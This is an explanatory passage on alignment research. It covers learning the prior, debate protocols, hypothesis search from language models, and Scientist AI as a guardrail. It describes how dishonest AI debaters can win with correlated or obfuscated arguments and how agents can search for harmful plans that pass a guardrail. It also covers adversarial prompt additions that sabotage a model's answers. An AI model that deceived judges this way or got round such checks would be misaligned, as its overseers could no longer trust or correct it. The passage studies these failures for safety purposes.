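Comparing two explanations that differ in a single sentence avoids part of the problem, because the probability of everything they share cancels out. But the evaluator still has to judge how well each version of the sentence agrees with the shared part, which is the question Shah and Irving left open.

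### Statements that shade into one another

People often deal with dependence between statements by putting them in groups, such as one about huskies and another about tomatoes, then giving each group a probability and multiplying. Irving's main example is meant to show that a large explanation may have no such groups.

The first statement in the series is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The second changes "quite like" to "very similar to", the third changes "large" to "big", and the fourth is that huskies are closely related to wolves. After many more small changes, the last statement is that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. The probability that all four husky statements are true is also about 0.9, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the tomato statement lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. But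 nobody can say where in the series the husky group ends.

A network that produces statements from points in a continuous space could realistically produce such a series, because small steps between two points give a chain of intermediate sentences. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that did almost exactly this. The intermediate sentences were nearly always grammatical and often kept to the same topic for a stretch. A statement can therefore have tens or hundreds of close variants, and an evaluator can't account for how it depends on the other statements by looking at only a few of these. The experiment also produced "i can't do it" followed immediately by "i can do it". An explanation that asserts both has probability zero, so the network would have to attach probabilities to its statements, which makes the explanation even harder to judge.

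Irving warned that a dishonest debater could argue for a probability that is much too low by choosing statements that look independent but aren't. He compared this to lying with statistics. For example, with a hundred paraphrases of the husky statement, the debater could multiply 0.9 by itself a hundred times and report a probability of 0.00003, when the right answer is close to 0.9.

A debater can also exaggerate in the other direction. Suppose separate debates are held on how likely inflation is to land in each of twenty ranges that don't overlap. A debater who claims 20 per cent for every range sounds moderate in each debate, but the claims add up to 400 per cent. Nobody will notice if each debate covers only one or two ranges. Irving thought a working version of Christiano's scheme would have to sample claims from across the explanation, estimate their total and lower it when it is too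 high.

Judges can miss contradictions between debates in the same way. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. In the example, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI system could defend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without either judge noticing the contradiction. Hubinger suggested letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about a different question. This catches the contradiction about supply, but it doesn't help if an inconsistency is spread over too many statements for a short summary to show it to a person.

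### What pairs of statements leave out

Irving hoped that judgements about small groups of statements might still be enough. He speculated that one could compute an explanation's probability from the probabilities of all groups of $n$ statements in it, for some manageable $n$. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a fair four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true when $n$ is two.

Each event below is a pair of numbers, and it happens if the die lands on either of them.

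| | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| Each event alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three together | 1/4 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, any two events share one number, and it is always 1, so all three happen together whenever the die lands on 1. In the right-hand column, any two events also share one number, but no number belongs to all three, so they never happen together. Someone who knows only the probability of each event and each pair can't tell the columns apart. They would probably multiply the three probabilities of 1/2 and get 1/8 for all three happening together, which is wrong in both cases.

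A dishonest debater can use this to defend an impossible explanation. Suppose an explanation of a recession claims that household debt grew faster than wages, wages grew faster than prices, and prices grew faster than household debt. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If the judge considers two claims at a time, the debater can truthfully show that every pair is possible and then present the whole explanation as reasonably likely, even though its correct log prior is minus infinity. In the left-hand column's situation, the debater can instead use the same pairs to make a sound explanation look half as probable as it is.

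Checking larger groups of claims doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose an explanation lists fifty quantities and claims that each grows faster than the next, and that the last grows faster than the first. Any forty-nine of these claims are consistent, even though all fifty can't be true together.

Shah argued that as AI systems become more capable, some debater will eventually find arguments that exploit the gap between small groups and the whole. He saw three possible ways around this: such arguments may not exist, a slightly wrong prior may do little damage, or people may be able to use larger groups as the systems improve. Irving leaned towards a weaker version of the first, but acknowledged that the whole scheme might not work. He thought an assumption that is only approximately true can still be safe if people know how it fails and leave enough margin. For example, engineers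 can prove that the rounding errors in certain calculations stay small for every input, so even a highly intelligent system couldn't find an exception. Nobody has yet worked out such margins for explanations.

### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest opponent can easily expose the recession story by reading out its three claims together, but only if the opponent knows where the contradiction is. In 2020 Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters may know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither can locate it. Such arguments arose naturally in the experiments behind her report.

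Her example uses prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test tells the honest opponent that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But the opponent can't tell which one, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Whichever range the opponent challenges, the dishonest debater divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim again, until a range is small enough for the judge to check. That range will almost certainly contain no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

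When an explanation is the size of a library, a debater could defend an implausible one by splitting it into thousands of individually reasonable statements, even if both sides have good reason to think that some of them can't be true together.

One remedy, from 2024, is to make debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. This removes the obfuscation but gives up the reason for using debate on a large explanation, which is that only one branch has to be examined.

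### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol that changes who has to find the mistake. One AI system, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she claims is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. If Alice is right about the direction, she earns more the further off Bob's probability is.

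Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither system knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. Hiding the flaw therefore helps Alice very little, whereas it would have won the older kind of debate.

The guarantee holds only if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. An honest Alice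 may lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

Bob also needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the bound on the extra work grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so each split must have few subclaims. The result holds only on average over many questions. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The theorem is about idealised debaters, and it does not establish whether training produces them.

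### Why long conjunctions are the worst case

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives a guarantee for each individual question and makes honesty the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support a claim and the claim is false, each draw has at least a one in four chance of landing on a lie. If she relies on 50 studies out of 99, a single bad study would reverse the result, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

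Over $d$ rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. The tree described earlier, with ten branches at each of twelve levels, has a trillion readable pieces. If $\rho$ were 4 at every level, catching a lie would take on the order of 17 million debates, which is a lot but far fewer than a trillion. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that can only be queried.

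For a claim that is true only if all of its $n$ parts are true, $\rho$ equals $n$, because a single false part makes the claim false and a random draw has a $1/n$ chance of finding it. With ten parts at each of twelve levels, the method takes as much work as checking all trillion pieces.

This is a problem for the plausibility judgement, because a whole explanation is true only if everything in it is true. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no doesn't obviously help. The log prior is a sum over statements, so if the evaluator overestimates the log probability of each of a million statements by 0.001 nats, the total is too high by 1,000 nats. Predictions can be much more robust, at least where several independent passages of the library support the same forecast. A debate about what the library implies for next year's unemployment may therefore work even if a debate about the library's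 plausibility doesn't.

All these protocols also rely on the judge at the end. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from the verdicts. They find cases where competing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones make only a few mistakes. They also argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from facts it has learned that people haven't. This is close to Christiano's reason for wanting a large explanation.

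Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels need not cause many more than $k$ mistakes in the long run. But they construct debates where learners with a perfect judge would make at most, say, 20 mistakes in total, and where $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $20k$. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm in practical debates. Still, a judge who makes the common human errors described in an earlier section will regularly give wrong verdicts.

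Replacing the judge with an AI system may not help. Carro, Mester and colleagues report that people can correct their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models don't (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

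## Searching for explanations, and keeping one or many

The evaluator and the debaters can only judge an explanation once somebody has found it. Engineers find good neural networks by gradient descent. They use calculus to work out how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjust all the weights at once in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't work on sentences, because they can't be changed by tiny amounts. Nothing lies one per cent of the way from "debt causes recessions" to "interest rates cause recessions", and changing "rises" to "falls" reverses a claim. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024), which treats text as the adjustable part of a model, describes that text as discrete and also sequential, meaning that each word depends on the words before it.

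There are also far too many texts to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of just 100 tokens. Almost all of them are nonsense, and an evaluator would predict equally badly from any of those, so if a search starts among them, the results don't indicate which text to try next.

### Searching where people would look

Christiano proposed imitating how people come up with explanations. People would write candidates or suggest changes to the current one, and engineers would train a network to do the same. The network would turn a short list of numbers into an explanation, so the search could adjust the numbers instead of the words and use gradient descent again. The network that imitates the evaluator's fit judgements would take the same numbers as input, so it wouldn't have to process pages of text at every step.

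He hoped that imitating people's exploration would be easy compared with the rest of the scheme, and that searching among the numbers would be easier than the corresponding search among neural networks. The scheme depends on both, and he considered both quite plausible. For explanations too large for one person, the network would imitate a person exploring with the help of AI assistants.

A space of explanations learned from people should contain little nonsense, so it already excludes some explanations that the prior would otherwise give low probability. But the search is also unlikely to find an explanation that no person would have thought of, so van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection still applies.

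### Propose in words, test in code

Language models are a more convenient source of candidates because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

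GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules in words, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each remaining rule. A computer ran the programs on the example pairs and reported any mistakes, and GPT-4 revised the programs up to three times. The program that reproduced the most examples then predicted the new grid.

| How GPT-4 worked | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answered directly | 17 |
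| Stated a rule in words, then answered | 19 |
| Wrote programs without stating a rule | 23 |
| Stated rules, condensed them, wrote programs | 30 |
| Wrote programs for a rule a person picked from its 64 | 33 |
| Wrote programs for a rule a person had written | 45 |

Newer models solve nearly all puzzles of this kind, so the totals are out of date, but the system's failures are still informative. Even with a person picking the rule, the system missed 67 puzzles. In 51 of those, better selection could not have helped, because none of GPT-4's 64 candidate rules was correct.

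A correct explanation can appear to fit badly if the evaluator can't apply it. She then gives the known answers a low probability, and the search discards the explanation. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved only 19 puzzles, as in the second row, when it had to apply rules that people had written, although programs based on those rules solved 45.

Programs that reproduced every example almost always got the new grid right too, but this probably depends on the puzzles. A ten-by-ten grid in ten colours can be filled in $10^{100}$ ways, so a wrong rule will rarely produce the correct grid by accident. A husky label, however, has only two possible values, and the snow rule gets thousands of them right even though it is wrong.

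*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) similarly reports that language models were very good at proposing rules, but that the strong results came from pairing them with a separate program that filtered the proposals.

Proposing candidates after looking at the data greatly reduces how many the search must consider. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* models how people generalise from a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, to others that might follow the same hidden rule. Its model uses a language model to propose rules, and it matched people closely after 50 to 100 proposals, whereas an earlier model of the same task considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. The match was poor when the language model proposed rules without seeing the numbers.

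### Turning words into numbers and back

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use gradients to search for explanations written in words. Each explanation consists of short descriptions that are true or false of a text, such as "discusses the U.S. Election". A neural network represents each text as a list of numbers, or a point in space. The search temporarily replaces each description with a direction in that space and uses gradient descent to find the direction that best accounts for the data. It then sorts some texts by how far they lie in that direction, asks a language model what the texts at one end have in common, and uses the answer as the new description. The procedure repeatedly drops the least useful description and finds a replacement.

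This resembles Christiano's idea, except that the space comes from an existing network instead of from people's attempts to explain things. Using directions and repeating the replacement each improved the results on datasets where the researchers knew the right descriptions.

However, translating the explanation back into words can lose some of its meaning. When the method sorted encyclopedia entries, it recovered "athlete" as "sports", which picked out almost the same entries. But its closest match for "artist" was "music", and it offered "a specific species of plant or animal" for both "plant" and "animal". Some of these groupings are sensible, but a forecaster who relies on the words is using a slightly different explanation from the one found using gradients.

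### Explanations against a trained network

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares several search methods on 194 datasets to see whether explanations help when the cases differ from the training data. Seven of the tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting which of two headlines will get more clicks, use real data. Each of these has one test set from the same source as the training data and another from a different source or subject area.

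One search method, HypoGeniC, keeps a set of scored hypotheses. It mostly uses those that score well, occasionally tries others, and generates new ones when the existing ones fail on difficult examples. A typical hypothesis is that arguments are more persuasive when their author establishes expertise in the subject. A second method adds findings from research papers. A language model then applies the hypotheses to each test case.

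For comparison, the researchers trained a network with 8 billion weights directly on the labelled data. It was right on 77.3 per cent of the data from different sources. The table gives the corresponding percentages for four language models, averaged over the seven tasks.

| What the language model had | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task description | 60.1 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
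| A few labelled examples | 68.9 | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| Hypotheses from research papers | 62.5 | 62.0 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Hypotheses from data (HypoGeniC) | 77.8 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Hypotheses from data and papers | 78.0 | 76.2 | 74.9 | 75.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe the hypotheses as on a par with the trained network. That is fair for Qwen, but the other models are 1 to 2.5 points behind the network even with their best hypotheses. Standard errors are typically 2 to 4 points, so these gaps could be due to chance.

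On the familiar data, the trained network got 84.7 per cent right and the best hypotheses were 8.7 points behind. On new sources, the network's accuracy fell by 7.4 points, while the accuracy of Qwen's hypotheses didn't fall. This is what we would expect if readable explanations leave out some of the shortcuts that a network picks up. It isn't a clean test, though, because Qwen has 72 billion weights, nine times as many as the trained network, and had already learned a lot about reviews and headlines.

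The result also shows how Christiano's score could go wrong. If the network and the hypotheses each give every answer a constant, well-calibrated confidence, the network scores about 0.12 nats per case better on familiar data. After about 170 cases, this advantage would outweigh the billion-to-one penalty for blind trust in the earlier example. The search would then choose the network, even though Qwen's hypotheses did as well on new sources.

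Plausibility was a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments. GPT-4o rated the hypotheses' plausibility on a five-point scale, and those from research papers alone scored highest, averaging 4.2 compared with 3.9 for HypoGeniC's. Yet predictions from the papers' hypotheses were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for HypoGeniC's. Human judges might be better than GPT-4o at recognising which hypotheses predict accurately.

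How well an explanation fits the data depends on who applies it. Qwen scored 78.0 per cent with its own best hypotheses, but GPT-4o-mini scored only 64.7 per cent with them, less than it did with a few labelled examples. A search that uses a network in place of the evaluator may therefore find explanations that suit only the network.

### Finding the rule and not just the answer

Nobody knows the true explanation for real data, so good predictions on it don't show whether an explanation is true. Liu and colleagues therefore also invented datasets with hidden rules, such as a college that admits students who have an A in maths and at least one publication. They scored the search by multiplying how many of the relevant features it found by how accurately it described their effects.

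The best model scored 93.8 per cent on the simplest rules, but the best score fell to 38.8 per cent when a rule combined features in three or four layers. Random errors in the labels or irrelevant features in the descriptions caused drops of similar size. These models are much weaker than the best ones of 2026, so current systems may well do better.

The researchers also reversed the admission rules, so that the college admitted students with an F in maths. Most of the models still found the simplest reversed rules, but their average score on more complex ones fell below 15 per cent. In the scheme's terms, the search may never propose an explanation that is true but odd, and if it does, the evaluator gives that explanation a low prior. Extra data can overcome the low prior, but only if the search has proposed the explanation.

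Researchers have since built more tests with known answers. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) starts from public tables of data and adds hidden causal mechanisms, including effects that hold only for one subgroup and trends that reverse once the data are split into groups. It notes that a hypothesis can name the right variables and still get the effect's direction or size wrong. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that earlier tests on empirical data generally lacked a fully specified mechanism. In one version of the experiment in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a language model sees the results of 100 real measurements on neural-network designs before it proposes ten hypotheses. The researchers collect plausibility ratings separately, from models that see only a description of the benchmark, which keeps the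 prior apart from the evidence, as Christiano's score does.

### Prompts as a substitute for training

Instructions for a language model are also a kind of explanation, since they contain human-readable lessons from past cases. The reward-hacking study described earlier examined whether such instructions reveal bad behaviour. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares their performance with that of reinforcement learning.

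Their search also has a language model rewrite the instructions based on how they performed and any comments from the grader, such as an error message from a program. If the new version does better on a few tasks, the search tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. When its budget runs out, the search returns the instructions with the best average score.

The table shows the results on held-out questions for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

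| Task | Before | Reinforcement learning | Searched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other maths (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

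Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while the search used about 1,800 to 7,100. Readable text can therefore be competitive with training, at least on tasks where good advice helps. Competition maths was the exception, perhaps because mathematical skill is hard to teach in a page of instructions.

Most of the six tests use the same kind of question as the search did, so they give little evidence about distribution shift. The exception is the test of following precise instructions, which has kinds of requirement that were absent from the search. On that test, the instructions found by the search raised the score by only 1.7 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by one. Instructions written for Qwen3 8B also helped a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for instructions written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

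Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for additions to a model's instructions that would make it fail without contradicting the task. The resulting instructions included remarks about honey never spoiling, the length of the Nile and how dolphins sleep. With these added, GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it ended its answers with "final answer" instead of the answer. Someone checking the remarks for plausibility would have little reason to object to them. The fresh human judgements in Barnes's procedure should help, since a person applying the instructions could ignore the remarks.

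A search that always revised the best instructions so far tended to get stuck, and raised the average on four of the tasks from 48.8 to 54.9. Agrawal and colleagues instead kept every version that did best on at least one question and picked versions to revise from among them, which raised the average to 61.3. Their search keeps many candidates in order to find one, but a forecaster could also keep several to make predictions.

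### Averaging the forecasts

Suppose two explanations of past recessions survive the search, with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4. Asked whether unemployment will rise next year, the evaluator says 0.9 if she assumes the first and 0.2 if she assumes the second. The better explanation alone gives a forecast of 0.9. Bayes' rule says to weight each forecast by the posterior of its explanation:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_Z P(Z \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, Z)$$

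This gives $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. If the posteriors are right, the average log loss is 0.94 nats for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.66 nats for a forecast of 0.62, so dropping the second explanation raises the average loss by 0.28 nats per such question.

Keeping only the best explanation can distort the forecast more when the search finds many explanations. The best may have a posterior probability of only 0.1 and give a forecast of 0.9, while dozens of others share the remaining 0.9 of the posterior and all give a forecast of 0.2. The weighted average is then 0.27, so keeping only the best explanation makes an unlikely event look likely.

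The number rules in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* show how the weights change with the data. Suppose someone draws the number 16 at random from a hidden set of numbers up to 100. The set might be the powers of two from 2 to 64 (six numbers), the squares (ten) or the even numbers (fifty), and all three seem equally plausible at first. Drawing 16 is more probable from a smaller set, so the posteriors are 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07 respectively. The chance that 36 is also in the set is 0.42, because 36 is both a square and an even number, but a forecaster who kept only the powers of two would put that chance at zero.

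If the next numbers are 8, 2 and 64, the squares are ruled out and the powers of two lead the even numbers by about 4,800 to 1, so averaging makes almost no difference. Likewise, the snow rule led by 1.7 million to 1 after 1,000 photographs, so an average over both rules would be wrong about huskies on grass almost as confidently as the snow rule alone. Averaging helps when the scores leave real doubt between explanations, but not when they strongly favour the wrong one.

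If an explanation starts with weight $w$ and the forecaster updates the weights after each outcome, the average forecast's total log loss exceeds that explanation's by at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats. This holds however long the series of forecasts is and whatever happens, including under distribution shift. For the recession account with posterior 0.4, the bound is 0.92 nats. But if nobody learns the answers, the weights never change, and the average can lose that much more than the explanation on every question.

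### Making the average work in practice

For each question in the training sample, a computer can pick one explanation at random, with probability equal to its posterior, and show the evaluator only that one. The imitator is then trained on a mixture of forecasts based on different explanations, and ordinary training with a logarithmic score pushes its answer towards their average. The evaluator doesn't have to do any averaging herself, so each question takes no more of her time than before.

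However, the imitator will miss how the answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose the recession question is asked about two countries, and each explanation gives the same forecast for both and treats the two outcomes as independent. The chance that unemployment rises in both is then $0.6 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.04$, or about 0.50. Someone who has only the two averaged forecasts would multiply 0.62 by itself and get 0.38. A planner who worries about several bad outcomes happening together should therefore ask about the combination directly, or keep the explanations separate.

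The same explanation can also be counted several times. If the search finds three paraphrases of the second account of recessions, and the evaluator rates each as plausible as the original idea, that account's share of the weight rises from 0.4 to two-thirds and the forecast falls from 0.62 to 0.43. The concept model removes exact duplicates before it weighs its proposals, but recognising that two long documents make the same claim is much harder.

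### Which of the two did Christiano mean?

Writers on the scheme disagree about whether it keeps one explanation or many. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano wanted $Z$ to represent a full posterior, and Barnes has also said that Christiano never meant a search for the single most probable explanation. But he described $Z$ as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that "works best on the historical data", which sounds like a single explanation. The *Notes* treats the scheme as a search for one explanation, on the grounds that it is hard to see how anything else could follow from the concrete descriptions.

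A remark in Christiano's proposal goes some way towards reconciling the two readings. He wrote that the plausibility term is really the *KL divergence* between the prior and $Z$, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. On this reading, $Z$ assigns probabilities to many possible accounts of the world, and the score subtracts

$$\text{KL}(Z \,\|\, \text{Prior}) = \sum_h Z(h) \ln \frac{Z(h)}{\text{Prior}(h)}$$

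where $h$ is one of those accounts. If $Z$ puts all its probability on a single account, this equals $-\ln \text{Prior}(h)$, and the score is the same as before. But suppose there are two accounts, equally plausible at first. Committing to one of them then costs 0.69 nats, whereas giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 costs only 0.02. The search commits only when the gain in fit pays for it.

The resulting $Z$ still isn't quite a Bayesian posterior, because the evaluator judges one past case at a time. Suppose one account gives the known answer a probability of 0.9 on half the cases and 0.2 on the rest, and the other account does the reverse. An even mixture gives every answer 0.55 and beats each account by 0.26 nats per case. That advantage is correct if each case follows one account or the other at random. But if a single account holds for every case and she doesn't know which, the mixture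 scores better than it should. The same weakness made a coin of unknown bias look like a fair one.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would answer questions by working out what those theories imply. Each answer should average what the theories imply, weighting each theory by its Bayesian posterior probability (its probability given the data). If the world model generates theories in proportion to these probabilities, a plain average over a sample of them is enough.

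In Christiano's scheme, a human evaluator, or a network that imitates her, applies the explanation, and the forecasts stay close to what a person would say. In Scientist AI, a trained network does the inference, and Bengio and colleagues avoid imitating people because they think an imitator could pick up human deceptiveness and the drive for self-preservation. The system would still summarise its reasons, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any step in more depth.

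A forecast can influence the event it is about. A published election forecast, for instance, can change how people vote, and a system that learned to exploit this could make its own forecasts come true. To prevent this, the system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

Bengio and colleagues want human scientists to use the system for research, and want it to serve as a *guardrail* for AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

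### How cautious a guardrail should be

The choice between one explanation and many matters most when a guardrail estimates the chance of a disaster. Suppose an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster under a theory with a posterior of 0.95, and a 30 per cent chance under a theory with a posterior of 0.05. Using only the more probable theory gives an estimate of 0.1 per cent, while averaging the two, weighted by their posteriors, gives 1.6 per cent. A more cautious guardrail could use the most pessimistic theory whose posterior exceeds some minimum, such as 1 per cent, and its estimate would be 30 per cent.

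The average also puts an upper limit on the real chance of harm. If the true theory has a posterior of at least $w$, that chance can't exceed the average divided by $w$. With $w = 0.05$, an average of 1.6 per cent only guarantees that the real chance is at most 32 per cent. To guarantee that it is below 1 per cent, the guardrail would have to require an average below 0.05 per cent.

If the true theory is on the list, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below a hundredth of its prior, however long the record grows. This follows from the same kind of argument that limited how often a wrong explanation beats the true one by luck. But if the true theory's prior was one in a million, a hundredth of that is one in a hundred million. A guardrail that checked every theory above that level would probably block nearly every useful action, because at least one of those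 theories would predict disaster from almost anything.

More data lower the posteriors of false theories that disagree with the record. They don't count against a false theory that agrees with the true one about everything on record and differs only about an action nobody has tried. For such actions, the guardrail depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior will favour honest theories over theories with hidden agendas. Christiano's worry about universal priors suggests the opposite, since he suspected that a reasoning agent with its own goals might be the most efficient way to predict well.

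### What the plan takes for granted

Bengio and colleagues claim that their system would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probabilities, and more computation should bring the network closer to it. But getting close on average is not enough for a guardrail. In the experiments with city maps and planetary orbits, networks that scored very well on familiar questions gave very different or physically wrong answers to other questions. An inference machine trained to approximate a posterior also has an inductive bias, which could matter when it is asked about a rare and dangerous action.

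An agent may also search for plans that pass the guardrail, whereas ordinary questions aren't chosen that way. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass. More capable agents can search through more plans, so a fixed error rate gives less protection as agents improve. A search for explanations has the same problem, because it can find explanations that are overrated.

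Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues write that it appears impossible to state formally how right behaviour differs from wrong without listing every case, and they use this to explain why it is dangerous to give goals to an agent. A guardrail needs such a definition too, though a rougher one may be enough, because a guardrail that blocks too much is mainly a nuisance. But if the definition misses a harmful action, every theory will give that action a low probability of harm, and averaging over more theories won't change that.

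The 2025 paper argues for a research plan and uses no equations. The closest published experiments are much smaller. The concept model weighs about a hundred proposed rules for sets of numbers or shapes, and turns each rule into a short program that gives an exact answer. Scientist AI would have to weigh theories about people, economies and other AI systems, and no short program can work out what those theories imply.

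## Explanations read out of a trained network

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes says the biggest problem with explanations made of text is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. A person can learn to recognise a breed of dog from a few photographs without being able to write down what she looks for, and a text containing everything a vision network has learned about images would be extremely long. Diagrams could help explain dog breeds, since people are very good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow written instructions about how proteins fold.

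Barnes's alternative is an explanation $Z$ made up of a neural network and notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another that the last neuron indicates a husky. An evaluator who assumes the notes are true can label a photograph by running the network on it and looking at the last neuron. She can also use the parts that indicate pointy ears, a tail or a fluffy coat to answer other questions about the picture.

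The notes don't have to cover everything. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs. With only a text to go on, the person would have to calculate where the edges are in each picture, pixel by pixel. Notes on which parts of a network respond to floppy ears or tails would make the job manageable, without the person needing to know how the network finds an edge.

To find such an explanation, engineers could first train a network on the past cases in the ordinary way, so that it contains useful features. They would then adjust the weights and the notes together to raise the usual score. Barnes thinks this is probably easier than searching for a text that holds all the information that the weights contain.

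### A snow detector labelled "husky"

A wrong note does not always reduce the fit. Suppose one part of the network responds to snow, the last neuron depends on that part, and its note reads "husky detector". Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, so an evaluator who trusts the note gives the right labels, and the fit is the same as if the part detected huskies.

The matter therefore has to be decided on plausibility, which in this version of the scheme includes whether the notes make sense given the network's wiring. In Barnes's example, a high enough value on the snow detector makes the husky detector fire, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat. A person who saw this could reject it as implausible.

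Changing the notes alone can't fix such a network. If the note reads "snow", the network evidently treats snow as proof of a husky, which is implausible. If it reads "husky", the husky detector isn't connected to anything that looks like a dog. To get a high plausibility score, the search has to change the weights until the last neuron depends on ears and fur.

However, the evaluator can only spot the false note if the notes on the parts below it are right. If those notes call white patches "pale fur", the wiring looks sensible. She would have to follow the notes down to parts simple enough to test directly, such as detectors for edges and colours, but a large network has far too many connections for one person to do this. Barnes says it isn't clear what kind of notes would let a person understand a computation well enough to judge its plausibility. As in the husky example, if a network that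 uses snow fits slightly better, its better fit will still outweigh her objection once the record is long enough.

### Train first and read afterwards

In *Microscope AI*, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, engineers first train a network in the ordinary way and then examine what it has learned. People use that knowledge to do the task themselves, without using the network's outputs. Barnes sees two safety advantages. Nobody has to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect everything before they rely on it, so they won't unknowingly use a concept that generalises badly. They can also remove or modify the parts they don't like.

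OpenAI built a small version for vision, the OpenAI Microscope, which shows several kinds of picture for every significant neuron and layer in a set of image networks. Barnes reports that the team learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. She adds that it's hard to say whether such tools let a person use everything a network has learned.

In microscope AI, people judge what the network has learned only after training, when it may already rely on snow. Imitative generalisation searches directly among networks that people can understand, so their judgement can influence which network they get. Both methods work only if an understandable version of the network's knowledge exists. Both also need a way to check whether a note is correct, because a search for plausible explanations will tend to produce notes that merely sound right.

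### Predicting a neuron from its description

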